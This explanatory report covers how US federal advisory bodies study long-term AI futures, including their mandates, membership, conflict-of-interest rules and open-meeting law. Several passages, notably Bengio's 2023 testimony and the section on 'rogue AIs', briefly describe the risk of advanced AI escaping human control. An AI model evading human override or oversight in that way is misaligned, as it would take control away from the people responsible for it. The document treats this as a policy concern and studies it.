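# How a US federal advisory group would study long-term AI futures

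## What long-term AI advice is and why governments ask for it

Long-term AI advice is advice to a government about what artificial intelligence (AI) may become over the coming years and decades, and about what to do while that is still uncertain. Governments ask for it mainly because the abilities of AI systems change within months, while power supply, treaties, school systems and weapons programmes take years to change, and a decision about any of them can bind a country for decades. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gives the example of two language models that the American company OpenAI released only months apart. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 scored below most people and GPT-4 scored around the human median.

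Governments' own attempts to keep pace with AI show the same mismatch. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon need not finish assessing its major systems until January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual National Defense Authorization Act). Meanwhile, developers release new frontier models (the most capable of their day) many times a year. Governments also fall behind when they wait for more certainty, because a ten-year project started only when the need is obvious produces its result ten years late.

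### What an advisory group can do

An advisory group can collect evidence, publish findings and recommend action, but it cannot spend public money on its recommendations, write regulations or give orders to an agency. The government is free to ignore its advice. In the United States, such a group is usually an advisory committee, which often has a working group of a few members gather evidence and draft text for the full committee to adopt.

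The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of senators who studied AI in 2023 and 2024, was a "working group" in a looser sense but had the same limits. Its recommendations mostly "encourage" Senate committees to act, because legislation still had to go through those committees.

Some bodies combine advising with decision-making. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI that would formulate policy as well as report. Its members are officials with decision-making authority, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chiefs of the armed services. However, Basumallik and colleagues observe that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

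Governments have several reasons to want a body with so little power. One is early warning. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argued for watching the field worldwide, in case changes abroad called for a change in US policy. Another is that AI does not fit the way governments divide their work. The senators formed their group because the subject did not fall neatly to any single committee. Basumallik and colleagues add a bureaucratic reason: in a department where programmes compete for the leadership's attention, a committee with a reporting deadline can force preparation that would otherwise be put off. They also give a less flattering reason, which is that such committees sometimes do more to signal concern than to start serious work, and the report can turn into box-checking if senior members delegate it to subordinates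 with less authority.

### American attempts since 2016

The White House report of 2016 followed five public workshops and a request for information that drew 161 responses. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress mandated, worked from 2018 to 2021 and produced more than 700 pages urging rapid adoption, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. The National AI Advisory Committee began in 2022, when the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed 27 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise the President. After the committee was realigned in 2023, NIST, the federal standards institute, listed nine focus areas for it, with "AI Futures" first. The senators published their roadmap in May 2024. The Pentagon's steering committee must deliver its report by 31 January 2027. CBS News reported the creation of another group,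 the Super Intelligence Force, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* on 4 October 2026. That group has 120 days to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which means its report is due around February 2027.

The Senate group held three briefings in the summer of 2023, including the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone, and then nine forums that autumn. The format was unusual in that senators moderated and left the experts to challenge one another. More than 150 experts took part, and the opening forum brought together the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, union presidents, and critics of the industry. Most of the resulting roadmap concerns near-term issues such as research funding, deepfakes, health care and elections. Its largest figure, at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation,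 came from the National Security Commission, which had wanted to reach that level by 2026.

A few paragraphs deal with the long term. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group noted wide disagreement about how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and about when it would count as achieved. The senators asked committees to define the term with the help of experts, judge how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and build a policy on the result. They also wanted intelligence agencies to keep monitoring adversaries' work on AGI, and they wanted a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy treats nuclear weapons data.

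These are the right questions, but the senators did not set a deadline for the AGI work or assign it to a named committee. Nineteen months later, Congress did both in Section 1535, but only for the Pentagon.

### The terms

The senators' complaint about definitions still holds. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. A single system would qualify if it could do the mental work of an accountant, a programmer and a diplomat without being rebuilt for each job. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it only plays the board game Go, even though it plays far better than people.

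Beyond that, definitions differ. Congress used the term in Section 1535 without defining it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found a definition in an earlier version of the act that covered systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Lawfare itself defines the term as a highly advanced AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. Showing potential is an easier standard to meet than performing, and doing well on separate tasks is probably easier than doing a job. The Pentagon's committee could therefore reach quite different answers to "how soon?" depending on which definition it adopts.

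Superintelligence, written as one word, means AI far beyond the best people in nearly every field. For example, a single system might prove theorems that the best mathematicians cannot, design better drugs than the best chemists and plan better military campaigns than the best generals. The two-word "super intelligence" is a different term, which the US government adopted by executive order on 29 September 2026 as its name for artificial intelligence in general. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the phrase more aspirational than accurate. We therefore can't tell from the name of the Super Intelligence Force whether its members will study superintelligence. The topics that Hindustan Times lists for it include financial services, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply.

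A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later score. In their covering letter to the 2016 report, White House officials John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years. Anyone can check that forecast in October 2036, though a percentage would have allowed more precise scoring.

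A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future. For example, it might describe a year in which a rival state fields AGI first and American commanders have weeks to decide how much authority to give their own machines. Planners use scenarios to find out which of their current plans would fail in such a future, whether or not anyone believes it will happen.

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions, and forecasts and scenarios are among its tools. The British discussion paper, for example, covered what AI systems could do, what had driven the progress, how capabilities might develop and which risks could follow. Eight outside experts commented on it before governments met at the summit.

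Foresight on AI is hard because of deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on how the system works, or on how to value the outcomes. An insurer, by contrast, does not know whose house will burn but has a good idea how many will. The abilities of the next AI model are one example of deep uncertainty. The UK government explained in 2023 that researchers can use the amount of computing power and data to predict how well a language model will guess the next word of a text, which is the task developers train it on. Average performance over many other tasks is also fairly predictable. But nobody could reliably say in advance which specific new abilities a larger model would gain, and experts disagreed about whether the known weaknesses would last.

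### A date or a level of capability

"Long-term" can mean a distant date, such as 2050, or a high level of capability, such as AGI, whenever it comes. In 2016 the two coincided, because White House officials thought human-level general AI very unlikely before 2036. They concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", a line quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). They still recommended monitoring and "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies risks from advanced AI, called the result very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

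In 2016 the reasoning was that general AI was decades away and so did not need to shape policy yet, beyond some research and monitoring. Some forecasters now expect it within a few years, while others still hold to earlier estimates of around mid-century. A government whose advisers disagree by decades can hardly assume that general AI is far off. By 2023 the UK government thought that developers could build advanced general-purpose AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions on their own, in the "not too distant future", though it acknowledged that the timing was disputed.

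The U.S. Congress set no target year in the remit of the Pentagon's committee. It asked for a policy on AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for an analysis of technical trends "across multiple time horizons". The report is due ten months after the deadline for setting up the committee, whose mandate ends on 31 December 2027. The White House once placed this subject beyond 2036, almost nine years after the committee will close. Congress's decision to assign it to the committee now is evidence of what it wants the Pentagon to prepare for, but not of when AGI will arrive.

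An advisory group has to choose whether to define "long-term" by date or by capability, because each definition leaves something out. If the group studies only the effects of AI after 2040, it would miss the arrival of AGI in 2029. Defining the work by capability would leave out the slow consequences of systems that already exist. For example, a power station built for today's data centres may run for forty years whether or not AGI ever comes. This approach also needs an agreed definition of the capability, and there is none for AGI. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group tried to cover both meanings by proposing rules that depend on what AI systems can do and that address short-, medium- and long-term risks. The rules would use proxy measures where tests cannot yet measure a capability directly.

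### Transformation within years or gradual spread

Any group that takes evidence on these questions will hear from some people who expect AI to transform economies and security within years, and from others who expect it to spread gradually over decades, as electricity did.

People who expect transformation within years start from the trend in AI capability. The UK government set out much of the usual evidence in 2023. Over the preceding decade, developers had increased the computing power used in training by a factor of 55 million. Better algorithms had each year roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result, and cheap improvements after training had added further gains. Each of these can drive progress by itself, so progress would probably continue if one stalled. Many of these people also expect that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each generation will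 help build the next one sooner.

People who expect AI to spread gradually focus on what it takes to put it to use. Even when a system does well in a test, a hospital or an army needs new procedures, training, liability rules and a good deal of trust before using it. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business and a member of the National Security Commission, was arguing for speed when he warned that "you can't just flip a switch and have these capabilities in place", FedScoop reported. Transport officials in 2016 likewise planned to allow more uses of self-driving cars and drones only as evidence of safe operation built up.

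Some in this camp also doubt that the trend in capability will continue. The UK government thought that sustaining the growth in computing and data past 2030 would probably require new approaches, since a single training run would cost hundreds of billions of pounds and developers would need more good data than is readily available on the internet. Its list of weaknesses, such as agents that get stuck in loops, describes the models of 2023 and is now out of date, but the argument about adoption does not depend on that list.

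Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI removes the obstacles to its own adoption. A firm would need far less reorganisation to use an agent that could learn its habits and records unaided than to use one that needs staff to prepare everything. Past forecasts do not settle the matter, because by the British account AI progress had greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains and fallen short in others. If transformation is a few years off, a government has to start its slow projects now, partly on guesswork. But starting now could leave it with power stations that nobody needs and a school curriculum designed for the wrong technology if AI takes decades to spread.

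## How a federal group is set up: mandate, members and legal rules

Most groups that advise the US executive branch come under one law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it partly because agencies had created so many committees that nobody had a reliable count, and partly because some committees gave industries private access to officials. The Act covers any committee, task force or similar group that Congress, the President or an agency sets up, or uses, to get advice for the President or federal officials. An AI group under the Act does most of its formal work in public, while a group outside it can usually meet in private and withhold its drafts.

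### From charter to expiry

A committee starts with a charter, a short document that sets out its purpose and duties, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The committee cannot meet or act until the responsible agency has filed the charter. Copies go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency or, for a committee that advises the President, to the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervises advisory committees across the government.

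Officials then choose the members. Under the Act they must make the membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view and keep special interests from improperly influencing the advice. Balance is hard to define for AI. A committee drawn half from AI companies and half from universities could look balanced even if all its members expected AGI by 2030. Courts have given little guidance. In a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, one of three appeals judges in Washington thought the committee balanced enough, another disagreed, and the third thought courts had no standard for judging. Extreme cases are easier to decide, as in 2020, when a federal judge halted the work of a commission on policing, partly because all its members came from law enforcement.

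Every committee also needs a designated federal officer, a government employee who attends all its meetings, normally approves the agenda and can end a meeting if the public interest requires it. The agency must announce each meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. Anyone can attend or send in a written statement. The head of the agency can close all or part of a meeting, but only for reasons Congress has listed, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets.

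The public can read the committee's minutes, working papers and drafts, except for material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. If the group makes forecasts, outsiders can see which probabilities the members considered and dropped before publishing.

A committee expires after two years unless the agency renews its charter or Congress has set a different term. Congress exempted the National AI Advisory Committee from the two-year limit, which suits work on long-term questions. When a committee that advises the President publishes a report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action the administration proposes or why it will take none.

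### Members with something to sell

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for or invest in the companies that build it. US ethics law treats these people differently depending on how they serve. Someone who joins a committee for personal expertise usually becomes a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. A criminal statute bars these members from taking part in matters that affect their own finances.

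However, agencies can grant waivers, and the ethics regulations contain an exception for advisory committees. The exception allows a member who works for an AI company to advise on a rule that would affect all developers alike, but not on a contract for that company. It covers most of what a long-term AI group discusses, from licensing to the power supply for data centres, because these topics affect developers as a class.

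Other members serve as representatives of an industry, a union or some other interest. They are not government employees, and the statute doesn't apply to them. The reasoning is that everyone knows whose interests they are there to defend.

While Andy Jassy sat on the National Security Commission on AI, the Amazon cloud business he ran was competing for a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion. His warning against delay may well have been right, but it was also good for Amazon.

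### Groups that the Act leaves out

The Act does not cover a committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Congress was worried about outsiders having private access to officials, which isn't a problem when officials consult one another. GSA's rules also exclude groups whose work is mainly operational, meaning they make or carry out government decisions.

Under GSA's rules, a working group that reports to a parent committee, and not directly to an official, can usually meet without public notice or an audience. But if the parent committee adopts the group's draft without discussion, the open-meeting rules apply to the working group as well. So the AI Futures working group of the National AI Advisory Committee could draft in private as long as the full committee discussed the text before adopting it. This lets members try out half-formed ideas, and the public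 still hears a debate about the result.

Groups of officials that include outsiders in their meetings have caused the most litigation. In 1993 President Clinton set up a health care reform task force of cabinet members and White House staff, chaired by Hillary Clinton. A doctors' association sued for access, arguing that the First Lady was not a federal employee. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton*, the federal appeals court in Washington decided that she counted as one for this purpose, so the task force was exempt.

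The task force also had a working group of several hundred people, some of them consultants. The judges sent that part of the case back to the lower court for more facts. They reasoned that a consultant who regularly attends and fully participates in meetings is a member, whatever their official title, and that a group with even one private citizen as a member loses the exemption. They also said that belonging to the task force did not exempt the working group, because with the task force itself exempt, the working group was where outsiders met the government.

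The same court defined membership much more narrowly in 2005. Vice President Cheney had led a group of officials that drew up an energy policy in 2001. The Sierra Club and Judicial Watch claimed that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. *In re Cheney* held that an outsider is a member of such a presidential group only if the President has given that person a vote or, where the group works by consensus, a veto. Attending every meeting and persuading everyone there does not make someone a member. The judges wanted to avoid a looser test that would let courts intrude on the President's ability to get confidential advice.

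The *Cheney* rule is easy to apply, but it also lets any White House hear from industry in secret simply by not giving industry participants a vote.

A group with private citizens as full members has less freedom to meet in private. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created through a defence act, met in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Working on national security therefore does not by itself exempt a group from the Act, although officials can still close the classified parts of a meeting.

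### Section 1535 and the bill behind it

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee mostly follows the officials-only model. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. In Section 1535, Congress named eleven more officials: the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The Secretary of Defense can add people from the military departments, other parts of the Pentagon and "innovation centers".

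The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is not on the list, though that office is in charge of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The combatant commanders, who would fight with these systems, are also missing. The Secretary could add both.

The committee has six responsibilities:

1. Formulate a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks.
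2. Analyse where the technology is heading. Congress listed frontier models, agents, chips that imitate the brain, cognitive science, infrastructure and new chip designs.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Analyse what would happen to military operations, doctrine, training and resources if the Pentagon built advanced AI into its networks.
5. Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails, ways for people to override the AI, resource needs and measurable goals.
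6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop options for defending against it.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, but may put the rest in a classified annex. If the committee had started on its deadline of 1 April 2026, it would have needed only about three meetings before the report. The committee continues for eleven months after the report is due, until 31 December 2027, but Congress has not asked it for any further written work.

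The section grew out of U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. Rounds was one of the four senators behind the bipartisan AI roadmap of 2024. His bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same chairs, members, report date and expiry date.

Congress changed the group's proposed duties more than its membership. Rounds proposed a study group with five duties, all built around AGI. Congress added a duty to formulate policy and put it first. It also widened the subject from AGI to advanced AI in general, and replaced an analysis of the technology's "current trajectory" with one of its "forecasted trajectory" over several time horizons. Finally, it added a requirement to meet every three months.

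Rounds had asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails" and new ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. Congress dropped the financing ideas and added technical guardrails and controls that would let people override the AI. The committee's written mandate therefore focuses more on keeping control of advanced AI than Rounds's proposal did.

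### What the committee has to settle

S. 2604 defined AGI by a system's potential to match people, a definition Congress later dropped. Rounds also excluded narrow systems built for particular jobs. Section 1535 defines only "innovation ecosystem" and "artificial intelligence", the latter by reference to the defence act for fiscal 2019.

The choice of definition affects the intelligence work as well as the forecasts. If a system needs only the potential to match people to count as AGI, almost any foreign company training large general-purpose models is pursuing it, and the committee would have dozens of programmes to assess. A definition based on doing whole jobs would shorten the list, but it might exclude a system that can plan a cyberattack even though it cannot do an office job.

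Even without AGI, the first duty is hard to interpret because it covers systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and Congress did not specify a date for the comparison. Developers have released more capable models since the law passed in December 2025. If the committee compares against that month, its policy covers systems already in use. If it compares against the day of its report, the policy could stop covering each new system as soon as somebody builds it. A fixed level of capability would avoid this, but the committee would have to choose the level and a way to measure it. It would need the same measure to decide when a system "approaches" AGI.

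The committee also has to choose its time horizons and decide how much human control to require. The guardrails must keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act, so someone could argue that human approval of each shot is impractical. That argument is much weaker for a decision to start a war, and the committee has to say at what point between these two cases it no longer justifies removing human approval.

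### Whether the committee has started

It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee by 1 April 2026 or the members have met. Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce either, so a lack of news is weak evidence that they didn't happen.

Other signs of the Pentagon's capacity are mixed at best. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office, whose head sits on the committee, the "Super Intelligence Office" but did not change its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

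Congress could still alter the committee through the defence act for fiscal 2027. The bill was not yet final in November, when members were seeking to add tighter controls on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, so the defence committees that receive the report in January will have different leaders from those that asked for it.

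### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Michael's Pentagon post also gives him a seat on the steering committee.

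According to Hindustan Times, which relies on other media reports, the charter names two outsiders: David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The White House had released little detail about the Force, so the charter is known mainly from secondhand accounts.

By these accounts, the Force must report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The proposals it is to examine include a legal requirement for AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. The findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the findings are due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon's report.

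According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump also wants the Force to hear from people outside government, including consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

The Force seems to have held its first meeting by 16 October, when Christoph wrote about it for the conservative site RedState in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*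 (2026).

So besides gathering advice, the Force's members are already negotiating with the companies whose legal duties they are supposed to assess. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. A president can create a body like this within days, and the next can abolish it as quickly.

### The order that renamed AI

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed an executive order that the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The old terms remain in statutes, and agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of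 Super Intelligence’*.

Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations only a week before the order, and then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

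For now, "super intelligence" means the same thing as "AI". The executive order uses the definition of AI in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the national AI initiative, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, concludes that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the reach of existing law.

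That may not last, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Kratsios must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the current one, and which other laws would need to change. He only has to send the proposal to the President, so it is unclear whether he met the deadline.

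The proposal has to reflect the abilities of "today's frontier systems", a far narrower category than the one in the statute. If Congress replaced the old definition with one for frontier systems, federal rules about ordinary AI, such as software that screens job applicants, might lose their legal basis. Changing only the name would avoid that but leave the law without a separate term for the most advanced systems.

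The National AI Advisory Committee takes its definition from the same chapter of law, so a new definition there could change what it advises on. The Pentagon's committee uses the definition from the 2019 defence act and would keep it unless Congress amended that act too. From January, the bill would need Democratic votes to pass. Trump is also trying to spread the term beyond the government. In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it mandatory. However, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

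The order creates a naming problem for anyone in government who writes about long-term AI. The Pentagon's report, for example, would presumably have to call a spam filter "super intelligence" and find another name for a system far beyond the best human experts. Defining terms clearly at the start of the report would solve most of this problem.

### Does the disclosure law reach either body?

The Pentagon's committee looks exempt because the thirteen officials Congress named all work for the government. But the Secretary can also appoint members from "innovation centers", and Congress defined the innovation ecosystem to include private companies and universities. If the Secretary appointed someone from a university laboratory as a full member, the committee would no longer consist wholly of federal employees. Pentagon lawyers could still argue that the committee is operational because it formulates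 policy, or that its report is for Congress and so falls outside a law about advice to the executive branch. The Secretary can avoid the dispute by choosing only people from the Pentagon's own innovation offices.

Whether the Act covers the Force depends almost entirely on whether Sacks or Rice has a vote or a veto. The description of them as external participants suggests that they don't. If so, the Act doesn't apply to the Force under *In re Cheney*, even if both attend every meeting. The 1993 ruling might have led to the opposite result, but the later ruling would carry more weight in the same court. Meetings with AI companies don't bring the Force under the Act either, so long as the companies have no say in its decisions.

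If one of the two did have a vote, Clayton might still be able to exempt the Force. Congress lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses if he determines that it cannot comply for reasons of national security. Trump, not Clayton's office, set up the Force, so the two sides would have to argue about whether that office "uses" it.

The conflict-of-interest statute also probably does not cover outsiders without a vote, because it applies to government employees. An investor who advises the Force informally does not have to disclose his holdings or stay out of discussions that affect them, unless the White House gives him a government post or imposes its own rules. A member of an ordinary advisory committee with the same investments would face more restrictions but probably have less influence.

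### The three designs compared

| | AI Futures working group | Pentagon steering committee | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Part of the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created by statute | Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 | The President's announcement and a charter known from press reports |
| **Members** | Outside experts from the parent committee | Thirteen named officials, plus others whom the Secretary chooses | Senior officials, with two reported outside participants |
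| **Openness** | Can draft in private; the parent debates in public | Can meet in private; must publish the unclassified report | No known duty to publish |
| **Planning horizon** | No year fixed in law | "Multiple time horizons", with no year fixed | None reported |
| **Product** | Draft text for the parent committee to adopt | A policy, a strategy and one report to Congress | One report to the President and his chief of staff |

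The working group includes people who build and study AI, and anyone can challenge its text before the parent committee adopts it. But public meetings limit what members can say. A scientist from an AI company is unlikely to say in public that her employer's safeguards are failing, and no one can discuss classified intelligence there. Drafting in private makes it easier for members to be candid about their employers, but it doesn't let them use classified intelligence. The conflict rules let company employees advise on most of the questions that matter to their employers, so readers need to know who drafted each part of the text.

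The Pentagon's committee has access to classified information, and its members can act on their own conclusions. An admiral can admit in a closed meeting that a plan would fail against an enemy with better AI. But few senior officers have trained a frontier model, so the committee depends on briefings from companies that want to sell to it. Its members also have institutional interests that financial disclosure forms would not show. The under secretary for acquisition, for example, helps decide how cautious the Pentagon should be about systems his own office buys. The public report gives outsiders one chance to check the committee's reasoning, unless all the important parts are in the classified annex.

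The Force has the most direct access to the President, and it can hear from companies without the delays of public notice and open meetings. Executives may speak more freely in private about what their models can do, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are sharing a warning or lobbying against a rule. Clayton could reduce that problem without revealing confidential advice by publishing the charter, a list of everyone the Force consults and the financial interests of its outside participants.

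## What the AI Futures working group did, from hearing to findings

The AI Futures working group came out of a reorganisation of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in 2023. In its first year, NAIAC had five working groups based on topics in its founding law, such as research, the workforce and competitiveness. It held three public meetings and delivered one long report. In June 2023, NIST announced that the committee planned to work on shorter time frames because generative AI was developing quickly. Over the next year, NAIAC met in public nearly every month and published short papers on single topics, according to its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024).

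The group was first called "AI Futures: Sustaining Innovation in Next Gen AI". By about mid-2024, the committee had cut its nine working groups to five and renamed this one "AI Futures – Preparedness, Opportunities, and Competitiveness". Although the new name put preparing for AI ahead of promoting it, a different working group was responsible for AI safety both before and after the change.

NAIAC's official web page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists six people in the renamed group. The chairs were Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot. The other members were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; Ashley Llorens, a managing director at Microsoft Research; Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice president at Amazon Web Services; and David Danks, a professor of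 data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego.

Four of the six therefore worked for companies that build or sell AI. This gave the group first-hand knowledge of frontier models, which few officials have. But nobody in the group came from a union or a civil rights organisation, although the full committee included Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

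### The hearing of 3 August 2023

NAIAC met on 19 July 2023 to discuss its working groups' priorities. On the same day, NIST announced an expert briefing for 3 August, giving exactly the 15 days' notice that the open-meeting rules normally require. The announcement, published in the Federal Register as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), invited experts to speak on "topics of interest" for the committee's second year but set no specific questions. The public could watch online and send written comments but could not speak.

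The main panel was titled "Harnessing AI for the Benefit of Humanity", though the resulting paper was about risks. The panel's speakers were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Francesca Rossi of IBM. A second panel discussed open-source generative AI models, which anyone can download and change. Its speakers were Percy Liang of Stanford, Joelle Pineau of Meta, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, and Abby Kukura of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank.

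In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) found it plausible that AI at and above human level could be worth quadrillions of dollars, as Russell had estimated. But he thought people would get those benefits only if they also dealt with the risks, which he said ranged from bias and discrimination, already well studied, to loss of control. He expected misuse to directly threaten the democratic process and national security within 1 to 3 years. He thought loss of control, which could put human existence at risk, could come "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty".

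The first of these windows closed in August 2026. Whether Bengio was right depends on what counts as a direct threat. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. This misuse was aimed at an election and happened within six months, but it doesn't qualify if a direct threat has to change an election result or shut down a public service.

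The second estimate is even harder to score because it gives the earliest date Bengio thought plausible, August 2028, rather than the date he expected. If nothing has happened by then, he will not have been wrong. A probability, such as 10% by August 2028, would have shown how worried he was and let the group compare his estimate with those of experts who disagreed.

Bengio wanted national regulation that the government could adapt quickly, and an international agreement. He thought the first step should be talks with China. The two countries would agree on standards for monitoring and managing AI risks, a way to revise those standards as research advanced, and a commitment not to use powerful AI to attack or destabilise each other. After that, other countries would be easier to bring in. Countries without advanced AI would also have to accept monitoring, because computer and biological viruses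 cross borders easily. In return, they would get a share of AI's benefits.

Bengio also proposed that academic laboratories work openly on AI safety and new ways to govern AI. A separate network of non-profit laboratories, mostly government-funded, would do classified work on defences against "rogue AIs", which somebody might build on purpose or lose control of by accident. The network would belong to several democratic countries, perhaps the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He thought this would bring in talent from outside the United States and let the work continue if democracy weakened in one of the countries.

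The two halves of this plan are in tension. If Western AI laboratories formed a secret network and worked closely with national security agencies, China might well see it as part of an arms race and be less willing to agree on standards. Bengio would presumably answer that an agreement with China would not stop a criminal group or an accident.

### The other witnesses

NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists written submissions from Bengio and Rossi for the August meeting, but none from Russell. Russell and Bengio, two of the three witnesses on the main panel, had both warned a Senate subcommittee about advanced AI in late July, within the two weeks before the meeting. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) said his work over the past decade had been an attempt to find out how people could keep power forever over machines that would eventually become more powerful than they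 are.

Rossi's perspective was different, at least judging by what the working group took from her. It cited one of her articles, on building trust in AI, to support the idea that companies should invest in governance and adopt ethics frameworks. That advice is compatible with Bengio's fears, but it would still make sense if loss of control never happened.

The panel therefore was not a clear test of Bengio's dates. A researcher who thought loss of control was decades away, or who thought the idea confused, could have said which of his assumptions was wrong, and the group would then have had a disagreement to explain. Rossi or one of the open-source speakers may have done this, but NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's published work, does not include minutes, which readers have to request by email.

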